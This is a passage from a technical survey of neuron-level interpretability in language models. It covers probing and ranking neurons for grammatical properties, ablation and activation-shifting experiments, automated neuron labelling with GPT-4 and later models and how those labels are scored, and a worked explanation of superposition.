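Testing the ranking with the original probe favors the ranking, which looks excellent, because the bottom neurons are the ones that probe gave little weight. A new probe got 80.6% using only the bottom 10% of neurons, so they held much of the same information even though the first probe relied little on them.

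As a baseline for these accuracies, giving each word its most frequent tag, without looking at the sentence, was right 91.6% of the time. A probe can therefore score about 90% using neurons that only identify the word, even if the network has nothing like a category of nouns.

Some properties took up far fewer neurons than others. For each tag, Dalvi and colleagues counted the highest-weighted neurons that together made up a quarter of the total weight. Nouns and verbs had several dozen, end-of-sentence punctuation had fewer than ten, and the names of months had a couple. Of the ten words that most strongly activated one month neuron, nine were months and the other was "presidential".

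### How few neurons are enough?

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the same method to BERT, XLNet, the recurrent network ELMo and a transformer version of ELMo. Here, a neuron is mostly a hidden dimension, and BERT has 9,984 across its layers. Durrani and colleagues trained a probe on all of a model's neurons, ranked the neurons, and trained new probes on the top-ranked ones, adding 1% of the neurons at a time until accuracy came within half a percentage point of the full probe's.

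In BERT, 400 neurons (4%) were enough to predict parts of speech. Marking where phrases begin and end took 1,000, and predicting supertags, which describe how each word combines with its neighbours, took 1,500. These counts depend heavily on how much loss is accepted. When Durrani and colleagues accepted a loss of about two points, parts of speech took 250 neurons and supertags took 698.

To check whether the probes were memorising words, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probes to predict those labels instead. A probe can only do this by learning each word's label separately. With all of BERT's neurons, a probe was 96.0% accurate on real part-of-speech tags and about 82% accurate on random labels. With the 400 selected neurons, it was 95.9% accurate on the real tags and about 64% on the random labels. The smaller set leaves much less room for memorisation,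 so the probe's accuracy on real tags is better evidence that those neurons encode grammar.

The ranking was less informative for complex syntax. Keeping the top fifth of BERT's neurons and setting the rest to zero gave 90.2% accuracy on parts of speech, against 28.5% for a random fifth. On supertags, the top fifth scored 75.1% and a random fifth 71.1%. Durrani and colleagues had also chosen the strengths of the two penalties partly to widen the gap between top and bottom neurons, so the top neurons' good results are to some extent a product of that choice.

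### Choosing neurons one at a time

A probe's weights depend on the penalties used in training and on how the neurons correlate with one another. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, 2020) therefore ranked neurons by how much they improved predictions on new data. The obvious way to do this is to train a probe on each neuron alone, keep the best neuron, train a probe on each pair that includes it, and so on. Choosing 50 of the 768 hidden dimensions in BERT's final layer this way would require training more than 37,000 probes for each property.

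They avoided this with a probe that needs training only once. For each value *v* of a property, such as past tense, they fitted a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the activations of words with that value. It has a mean $\mu_v$ and a matrix $\Sigma_v$ that records how the neurons vary together. For any set of neurons *C*, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(v \mid h_C) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h_C \mid \mu_{v,C},\, \Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h_C \mid \mu_{v',C},\, \Sigma_{v',C})}$$

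The probe for a new set of neurons needs no training, only the deletion of the other neurons' entries from the mean and the matrix. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 1 for past-tense verbs and −1 for present-tense verbs, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and the two tenses are equally common. If its activation for a verb is 0.5, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the verb is in the past tense.

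Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested 36 languages. Because accuracy can mislead, they measured how much of the uncertainty about a property a set of neurons removes, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Latin, the probe was right slightly over 65% of the time on average, but always guessing the most common value would have done as well, and the information measure was about zero. In multilingual BERT, roughly 35 neurons captured most of what the probe could find about a property. In fastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, it took about 10. For English, two BERT neurons were enough to separate most past-tense verbs from present-tense ones.

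The figure of 35 can leave out neurons that carry the property, because once the procedure has chosen a neuron, a near-copy of it adds almost nothing and drops down the list, however informative it would be alone. The method also assumes that activations follow bell curves, but many don't. Adding a neuron can't reduce the true amount of information, but it sometimes lowered the estimate, so Torroba Hennigen and colleagues reported the best estimate from any smaller set.

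When a small set of neurons is enough to predict a property, a random set of the same size may also predict it well. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) trained probes to predict whether a word was a particular part of speech, a task where guessing would be right half the time. With 30 neurons chosen at random from a layer of BERT, the probes averaged 81%, and with 100 they averaged 92%. Probes using the top neurons from the best ranking scored 95% and 98%. Random sets of 100 units in the LSTM had predicted sentiment similarly well.

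### Neurons shared by separate translators

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, ranked neurons without any grammatical labels. They reasoned that if separately trained networks all develop a similar neuron, it probably matters. They trained 18 LSTM translators on different data, three for each of five target languages and three that simply reproduced the English, and looked at the 500 units in the top layer of each encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. One of their scores for unit *i* of model *m* was its highest correlation with any unit of any other model:

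$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left|\rho\big(x_i^m, x_j^{m'}\big)\right|$$

The search for universal neurons in GPT-2 used the same idea six years later, with a correction for chance matches.

Setting the top 50 units to zero in an English–Spanish translator lowered its BLEU score, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 to 3 points for the bottom 50. Many of the top units had little to do with grammar. The word's position in the sentence explained 92% of the variation in one unit, and the word's identity explained 94% in another. Dalvi and colleagues compared this kind of ranking with their own and found that removing the neurons with the largest weights for grammatical tags hurt translation less than removing the neurons that different models shared.

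Bau and colleagues found a tense unit in an English–Arabic translator. Its activation was usually positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones, including irregular forms such as "held". Its best matches in the other Arabic translators had correlations of 0.66 and 0.57, compared with 0.33, 0.19 and 0.03 in the networks that only reproduced English. A network can copy a verb without working out its tense, so tense units seem to develop when the task requires the network to track tense.

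### Changing the tense of a translation

Bau and colleagues then tried to control the translations. They used a supervised classifier instead of the correlation ranking to find the encoder units that best predicted the tense, number or gender of the translated word. They set those units to a value based on their average activations for the two forms, and checked whether the Spanish word changed.

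Changing a single unit turned past tense into present 67% of the time and lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points. It turned present into past 49% of the time. In many of the failures, the word no longer corresponded to any tensed word in the translation, which Bau and colleagues count as a partial success. The best success rate was 37% for number and 21% for gender, both with five units. Using more units did not help with gender.

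Bau and colleagues suggest that number and gender are more distributed than tense. For gender, a low success rate might reflect a lack of suitable Spanish words as much as a lack of gender units. Spanish verbs have forms for each tense, but most nouns have a fixed gender, so changing the gender usually requires a different noun. In one example, the network changed the feminine "partes" (parties to an agreement) into the masculine "partidos" (political parties).

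### A strong probe can hide a bad ranking

By 2020, researchers usually judged a ranking of neurons by training a probe on the top-ranked ones, often the same kind of probe that had produced the ranking. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) pointed out two problems with this. The first is that accuracy depends on both the ranking and the probe, so a good probe can make up for a bad ranking.

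They worked mainly with multilingual BERT, using nine languages, 13 properties and three of the model's layers. Not every language has every property, which left 156 settings. They compared the linear and Gaussian rankings with a simple one of their own, which needs no probe. If $q(z)$ is the average activation vector of words with value *z*, the scores of the neurons are

$$r = \sum_{z, z'} |q(z) - q(z')|$$

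For Spanish gender, a neuron that averages 0.4 on masculine words and −0.1 on feminine ones has a difference of 0.5 and would rank above one that averages 0.4 and 0.3. The formula doesn't account for how much a neuron varies within each group, so a hidden dimension can rank highly just because its values are very large.

To separate the effect of the probe from that of the ranking, Antverg and Belinkov gave both probes every ranking, including each ranking in reverse and a random one. In almost half the settings, the probes were most accurate with the proper rankings and least accurate with the reversed ones, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe, given enough neurons, was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own. In other settings, the activations fitted bell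 curves so badly that the linear probe could be more accurate than the Gaussian one even with a random or reversed ranking.

Part of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorisation. The gap between its accuracy on real properties and its accuracy on random labels was smaller than the linear probe's. With small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better using the Gaussian probe's ranking than using its own. This could not be seen from the published accuracies of the two methods, because each probe was paired with its own ranking.

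### Shifting 50 neurons for Spanish gender

The second problem is that a probe measures what information is encoded, and the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons in one layer, ran the remaining layers, and looked at which words the model produced. They could do this only in English, Spanish and French, because those were the languages for which they had software to analyse the new words.

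They changed the neurons by moving them from the average for one value towards, and well past, the average for the other:

$$h_k \leftarrow h_k + \alpha_k\,\big(q_k(z') - q_k(z)\big)$$

The coefficient $\alpha_k$ was 8 for the top neuron and smaller for lower-ranked neurons. Suppose a neuron averages 0.3 for feminine words and 0.1 for masculine ones, and has the value 0.3 at "roja", the feminine form of "red". With a coefficient of 8, its new value is 0.3 + 8 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −1.3.

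If the neurons encode only gender, shifting them should turn "roja" into "rojo", the masculine form of the same word. Antverg and Belinkov counted how often the model kept the dictionary form but changed the property. In layer 2, shifting the 50 neurons whose averages differed most between Spanish genders had this result for 37% of words. The model produced a wrong word in 49% of cases, so about three-quarters of the errors were the intended change.

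The table gives the layer 2 results for each ranking. The percentage is the share of words whose grammatical property changed while their dictionary form stayed the same, measured at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping. The number in brackets is how many neurons had been shifted by that point.

| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
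| English number | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |
| Spanish tense | 20% (110) | 15% (140) | 27% (60) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| French gender | 17% (80) | 17% (80) | 22% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking, which had been the best for small sets of neurons in tests with probes, usually came last. The ranking by differences, which had usually trailed the other two in those tests, mostly came first. Neurons that are easy for a probe to read evidently don't always affect the output.

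The experiment gives weaker evidence for the difference ranking than against the Gaussian one. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, and the difference ranking puts the neurons with the largest differences first, so it produces the largest total shift for a given number of neurons. Antverg and Belinkov had criticised a similar bias, in which a test favours the method that resembles it. In another multilingual model, XLM-R, the linear ranking did about as well as the difference ranking overall, and on English tense in layer 7 it changed 34% of words, compared with 9% for the difference ranking.

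### Why zeroing the same neurons did nothing

When Antverg and Belinkov set the same 50 neurons for Spanish gender to zero, the model produced a wrong word in 1% of cases, and none of these errors was the right word in the wrong gender. In most settings, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without affecting the output. Zeroing 600 to 700 neurons caused many errors, but most of the new words were meaningless punctuation.

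From the ablation alone, one would have wrongly concluded that the 50 neurons had nothing to do with gender. One reason the ablation had little effect is that many other neurons probably also indicate that "roja" is feminine. Shifting the 50 neurons adds strong evidence for the masculine, which can outweigh the evidence from the others.

Another reason is that zero doesn't mean "off" for a hidden dimension, as it does for an MLP neuron with ReLU. If a dimension averages 0.3 for feminine words and 0.1 for masculine ones, zero is just another value close to both averages. In the example above, zeroing the neuron moves it by 0.3 and shifting it moves it by 1.6. Antverg and Belinkov found that small coefficients changed few words, so the size of the change mattered. The contrast between 37% and none is therefore partly a comparison of a large change with a small one.

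The task may also have made ablation look weak. Antverg and Belinkov did not hide any words, so BERT only had to reproduce words that were already in its input. It would probably need more of its information about gender to predict a hidden word from context.

So an ablation is much more informative when it does damage, as it did in the LSTM, than when it has no effect. In BERT, large changes to the activations of the 50 neurons are enough to change the gender of a word, but the model still gets the gender right without them.

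### Better probes and a vote among rankings

In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues built a probe that avoids some weaknesses of the earlier two. The earlier linear probe is always trained on all the neurons, so it does badly when a researcher later removes most of them. Stańczak and colleagues trained a linear probe on constantly changing random subsets of neurons, with the others set to zero, so that one set of weights would work for any subset.

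They compared the probes on 29 combinations of a language and a property, using random sets of neurons from multilingual BERT. With ten neurons, the new probe extracted more information than the old linear one in 99% of cases and more than the Gaussian one in half of them. With 250 neurons, it beat the Gaussian probe 99% of the time. The Gaussian probe's estimates often fell far below zero because it made wrong predictions with high confidence. But a probe trained afresh for each set of 50 neurons found more information than the new one (0.36 against 0.21, where 1 is all of the information). Sharing one probe across sets of neurons can therefore overstate how many neurons are needed to encode a property.

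The choice of ranking also affects whether languages seem to share neurons. Stańczak and colleagues found significant overlap between the top 30 neurons for number in English, Arabic, Polish, Portuguese and Russian. With the difference ranking, Antverg and Belinkov found that Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons for number in one layer, compared with 13 expected by chance. With the Gaussian ranking, languages shared almost none. Mueller and colleagues, who chose neurons by their effect on the verb, had also found little sharing in multilingual BERT. Languages may share more of the neurons that encode number than of those that affect agreement, but the methods differ too much to be sure.

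No one knows the correct list of neurons for a property, so Fan and colleagues compared six ranking methods by how well they agreed with one another. A method scored well if its top neurons also ranked near the top of the other lists. On parts of speech in BERT, the difference ranking scored highest at 0.53, and the method of Dalvi and colleagues scored 0.51. The Gaussian method scored 0.17 and a random list 0.02. Up to 66% of the top two methods' top neurons were the same, which is encouraging because the methods work in such different ways.

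Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a vote can go wrong if several of the methods are similar. Three of the six were linear probes that differed only in their penalties. A method that found a separate set of useful neurons would also score badly. More importantly, none of the six changes a neuron and measures the effect, so their agreement is evidence only about encoding.

### Readable without having an effect

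More recent work has found the same gap in larger models. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether zeroing the units listed for a grammatical phenomenon hurt the model's performance on it more when the list was more consistent, and found no significant relationship. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that the performance of syntax probes on a model does not explain the model's performance on tests of particular grammatical constructions.

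*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) found that a probe could read the right answer from a model's hidden state long before the model could reliably output it. The study used directions rather than single neurons, and its tasks were not specifically grammatical. It covered six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. After 1,000 steps, a probe could read the right answer almost perfectly in every model, but the largest model's own outputs scored only 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. That model reached 0.91 only at the end of training.

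Xun also added the probe's direction to the hidden state to see whether this pushed the model towards the right answer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, it had no clear effect compared with random directions. In four it made the answers worse, and in one it helped. The models' values along the direction grew as much as 57-fold, so a push of fixed size became relatively weaker, but Xun reports that stronger pushes made no difference either. Xun tested only one place in the network at a time, and a direction that does nothing at one layer might still work at another.

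## Why can a neuron's strongest examples mislead?

Researchers who use probes start with a property, such as tense, and look for neurons that encode it. Others start with a neuron, collect the inputs that activate it most, and name it after whatever those inputs share. Feucht and Bau trace this approach to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 proposed understanding a unit by finding the input that maximises its activation. The graduate students did much the same with text when they read 25 fragments for each of Geva and colleagues' neurons. This method needs no list of properties in advance, but the inputs it collects are a tiny and unusual sample of what a neuron does.

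### One neuron, four collections of text

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested whether a neuron keeps its apparent meaning across different collections of text. A neuron here is one dimension of the final layer's vector for the special token at the start of each sentence. They ran BERT on sentences from Quora questions, a question-answering dataset, Wikipedia and books. Annotators then read the sentences that activated a neuron most in each collection and noted any patterns.

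A neuron's top sentences could seem to share one simple concept in one collection and a different concept in another. The annotators found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron, when a neuron with one meaning should have produced one. A researcher who used only Wikipedia might have chosen a convincing label without learning that it failed on other collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, each collection covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so sentences from the same small region will have something in common whatever the neuron does. Third, people can see a pattern in a list that has none.

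The first two causes work together. If each sentence were a town on a map, a neuron's value would be the town's latitude. The northernmost towns, which are the neuron's strongest examples, might all be about bread in a collection of recipes and about penalties in a collection of sports reports. Each list looks coherent because neighbouring towns resemble each other, even though latitude doesn't represent either topic.

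The illusion also appeared for linear combinations of neurons, so studying a direction instead of a single neuron doesn't remove it. Some directions may still have the same meaning everywhere, while others have one only within a single dataset or a small region. To tell these apart, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a label on several datasets. Tigges and colleagues did this for sentiment, finding a direction in template reviews and then checking it on ordinary web pages.

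### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

Reading examples by hand is also slow. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the steps in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*. The researchers ran GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most, with the activation at each token. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some new text. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

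Suppose the explanation is "days of the week" and the text is "see you on Tuesday". If the real activations are 0, 0, 2 and 10, and the simulator predicts 0, 1, 0 and 9, the correlation is 0.96. If the simulator had predicted a high activation only for "you", the correlation would have been negative.

Most explanations scored poorly. The average score was 0.151, and in most layers the most common scores were close to 0. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, less than 1% of the total, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. Scores fell in later layers and in larger models. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4. GPT-4's scores improved when it generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on the neurons' responses to them.

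A neuron can score low because GPT-4 wrote a poor explanation, because the simulator misapplied a good one, or because no short explanation exists. Bills and colleagues found some evidence for the third cause. In layer 10, where neurons averaged 0.147, they searched for directions that were easy to explain and reached an average of 0.718. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which would make them hard to describe in a phrase. But the search adjusted each direction to raise its score, so some of the gain comes from that optimization.

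Bills and colleagues also defined a score based on what the neuron does to the model's output:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

$m(x)$ is the model's predictions on text *x*, and JSD measures how much two sets of predictions differ. In the top line, the simulated activations $s(x)$ replace the neuron's real ones, and in the bottom line, the neuron's average activation μ replaces them. If the JSD is 0.02 with the simulated activations and 0.05 with the average, the score is 0.6. This score takes a lot of computation, so they mostly used the correlation, which they considered a reasonable substitute.

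### Precision and recall of a label

A correlation doesn't show in what way a label is wrong. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, separated two kinds of error. A label may cover inputs that leave the neuron inactive, or the neuron may be active on inputs that the label doesn't cover. They measured these with

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron}}{\text{inputs that fit the label}}$$

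$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron}}{\text{inputs that activate the neuron}}$$

A neuron's strongest examples can hide low recall. In an invented example, a neuron is active on 400 of 10,000 texts, and someone labels it "French cooking" after reading the 20 texts that activate it most.

| | Top 20 texts | All 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the label | 20 | 50 |
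| Activate the neuron | 20 | 400 |
| Both | 20 | 45 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The label fits all of the top 20 texts, and texts that fit it are very likely to activate the neuron. But it accounts for only 45 of the 400 texts that activate the neuron. Adding a few random texts to the test, as Bills and colleagues did, helps only a little. Of the 10,000 texts, 355 activate the neuron without fitting the label, so five random texts would include at least one of them about 17% of the time.

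### Errors in the best GPT-4 labels

Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, or 0.6% of the total, and applied these measures to 300 of them. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each neuron's label and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the label. When checked by hand, more than 95% of the test sentences were valid.

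On average, over a third of the inputs that fitted a label did not activate the neuron (precision 0.64), and half of the inputs that activated the neuron did not fit the label (recall 0.50). The F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled "reflexive pronouns", was active for "themselves" but not for "herself".

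These labels are still far better than chance, and the test was strict in counting any activation above zero, however weak. A label that describes a neuron's strong responses well could therefore still have low recall. Whether that is a fault depends on how much the weak responses affect the model's output.

Among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the GPT-4 score. Every neuron scored between 0.8 and 1, so a strong correlation was unlikely, but within that range a higher score didn't indicate a better label. Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a perfect score. For example, a neuron might respond only to "2000" but be labeled "the years 2000 and 2001", which would give the label a precision of about 0.5. Bills and colleagues' score used five top texts and five random ones, and the top texts would all contain "2000". If one text in a thousand mentions 2001,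 there is only a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts would mention it and expose the mistake.

Some labels are too vague to be clearly right or wrong. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which may or may not include pasta. Others, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leave it unclear whether question marks count. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might suit explanations better. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) takes a step in this direction by writing labels in a structured language instead of free text.

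### Does changing the neuron change the concept?

Even a label with perfect precision and recall would show only what the neuron encodes. To test whether the model uses that information, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts, much as Vig and colleagues had done for gender. If a neuron encodes the year in "The year after 2023 is", then replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001.

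The researchers tested numbers, verbs, expressions of time and places, using tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's explanations matched the concept, swapped a growing share of them, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted. Neurons chosen this way did no better than random ones on most tasks, and beat them only for numbers.

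Some neurons did have the right effect, but the labels failed to pick them out. When Huang and colleagues instead ranked neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant words, swapping the top-ranked ones worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20% accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping all the neurons. The comparison slightly favours this second ranking, because it used the words from the test itself. Even so, they found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer in the predicted way.

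### A label for every neuron in Llama

In October 2024, the research organisation Transluce published descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, still used an explainer and a simulator but trained smaller, cheaper models for both roles. The explainer wrote 25 descriptions of each neuron, and they kept the one from which the simulator best predicted the neuron's activations. This cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

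Candidate descriptions of the same neuron could score very differently. For one neuron in the last layer, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. Because these neurons can have negative as well as positive activations, Choi and colleagues described the most negative and most positive examples separately. One neuron's most negative examples were about the Pacific Northwest, and its most positive ones included "eastern" and "east coast".

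On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. Part of the difference is probably because the explainer had 25 tries at each neuron and the expert made about three. Choi and colleagues found that scores rise steadily with the number of tries. They had also trained the simulator on automatic descriptions. When an ordinary model was used as the simulator, the scores were lower, at 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The 0.61 can't be compared directly with the 0.151 for GPT-2, because the model, the texts and the simulator all differed.

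These descriptions can also mislead because the explainer was given only texts with extreme activations, and each description was scored on 20 such texts and five random ones. Choi and colleagues say that neurons that matter to a particular answer may have less extreme activations, to which the description may not apply. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no connection to the Bible.

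### Testing the Transluce labels

Two groups tested these descriptions in 2025. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues had a model write five sentences that fitted a description and five neutral ones. A description passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron more, on average, than the neutral ones. Transluce's descriptions passed for 89.8% of the 2,560 neurons sampled.

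In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) looked at real text for 1,000 neurons in one layer. One of their measures, purity, is high when the texts that activate a neuron most strongly all express the described concept. Many neurons with high simulation scores had low purity, and the 10% with the best simulation scores had slightly lower purity than the rest of the sample.

The "French cooking" neuron would produce both results. Its label easily passes the first test because sentences about French cooking activate the neuron more than neutral ones do. But the neuron is also active on hundreds of other texts, which only the second test can detect. Even a label unrelated to its neuron would pass the first test about half the time. Puri and colleagues treat a neuron as a detector of the concept in its label, so what they call precision is close to what Huang and colleagues call recall.

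### Which scores can be trusted?

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) puts 19 methods of scoring explanations into one framework and tests them by removing correct labels from the data and, separately, by adding wrong ones. A useful score should fall sharply in both cases, but many common scores hardly changed. The scores that failed included those computed on a mixture of top and random texts, as in the work on GPT-2 and Llama, and those that use only the highest activations.

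The AUC, a score for rankings, also failed. The "French cooking" label would have an AUC of at least 0.88 despite its recall of 0.11, because the neuron is inactive on most texts that don't fit the label. Two of Puri and colleagues' four measures are rescaled versions of the AUC, so purity is probably the more informative result.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead recommend the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the concept over all inputs. They worked with image models, where people had usually judged labels by looking only at the images that activated a neuron most. That method measures only recall, and only at the highest activations. For the cooking neuron, the correlation is 0.31 when each text is counted as either active or inactive.

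Measuring the full correlation is expensive because most concepts are rare. Having three people check every image for one neuron and one label would cost about 600 dollars, and a small random sample might contain no example of the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues' paid raters were also wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, the 10,000 texts in the cooking example would yield about 1,300 false reports of French cooking and about 43 correct ones. The researchers therefore chose images that were likely to be informative and combined the ratings in a way that allowed for errors, which cut the cost about 150-fold. In their comparison, the best labels were weighted lists of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, which did better than descriptions written by language models.

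### Labels for what a neuron does

All these scores concern the inputs that activate a neuron. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an example of a feature that responds to text about business competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. Neither fact fully describes the feature, but together they suggest that it helps produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

They therefore wrote labels from the tokens that a neuron promotes, and tested them by holding the neuron at a high activation while the model wrote. Given a label, a second model had to distinguish the resulting text from two sets written with other neurons turned up. Labels based on outputs generally did better on this test, even against Transluce's labels, but labels based on top inputs were better at predicting activations. Combining the two sources usually gave the best results on both tests.

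By 2026, some researchers had stopped looking for a single label for each neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that split a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings and refine each description by checking it against the neuron's activations. But *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) still uses a language model to label each feature from at most five of its strongest examples, though the model then checks the label on new examples.

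Better language models have not removed the ambiguity in those examples. Neuronpedia, a website that collects such labels, lists two labels for the same neuron in GPT-2 small. GPT-4 Turbo's label is about personal names or locations, while GPT-5's is about a particular basketball player and runs of repeated numerals. For a learned feature in the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo's label is "words related to disasters or catastrophic events", while GPT-4o mini's is about the word "cat" and its variations. A list of texts that use the word "catastrophe" fits both labels. Telling them apart would require texts about cats, or about disasters described in other words.

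## Are concepts spread over many neurons, and do learned features describe them better?

Some neurons have no good label because they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to only one thing monosemantic. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

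### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in tiny networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover it:

$$h = Wx \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Here *x* lists the features, which are numbers between 0 and 1 and are usually 0. The compressed version of *x* is *h*, and *x′* is the network's reconstruction of *x*. Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one feature in *h*. The learned constant *b* is 0 in the example below.

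Suppose three equally common and equally important features, A, B and C, have to share two dimensions. The best arrangement puts their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The two hidden units then have the values

$$h_1 = A - 0.5B - 0.5C \qquad h_2 = 0.87B - 0.87C$$

Neither unit stands for a single feature. A negative value of the first could come from B or C. The second distinguishes B from C but does not respond to A. Rotating the axes would only produce other mixtures, because there are three features and only two units.

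To recover a feature, the network multiplies *h* by that feature's direction, adds up the results and applies ReLU.

| Input | Value of *h* | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B = 1 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A = 1, B = 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
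| A = 1, B = 1, C = 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, it gives the other two features readings of −0.5. ReLU turns both readings into 0, so the network recovers the input perfectly. When A and B are both fully active, each lowers the other's reading, and the network recovers them at half strength. If B is less than half as strong as A, it disappears. If all three features are equally active, they cancel out.

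The arrangement therefore works well when features are rarely active. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that activate at least one feature activate more than one, but if each is active half the time, most of them do.

It also depends on the ReLU. Without the ReLU, each reading of −0.5 would add 0.25 to the squared error, for a total of 0.5 whenever a single feature was active. The error would be lower if the network ignored C and gave A and B a dimension each, since it would then be 1 when C was active and 0 otherwise, or a third on average. With the ReLU, the triangle has no error in these cases.

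Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, they stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was zero 90% of the time, they stored all five, in a pentagon.

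The hidden units in these networks had no nonlinearity, so Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each neuron handled one feature when the features were always active, but all the neurons were highly polysemantic when each feature was active in only one input in a thousand. At frequencies in between, the same network had both single-feature and polysemantic neurons.

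Many of these neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, and the other features would appear only in its weaker activations. This would explain why a neuron's top examples can look coherent. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

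### Compound words and French text

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports a search for superposition in the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers chose 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose parts mean something different on their own. A model receives "social" and "security" as separate tokens, so some part of it has to recognise the combination.

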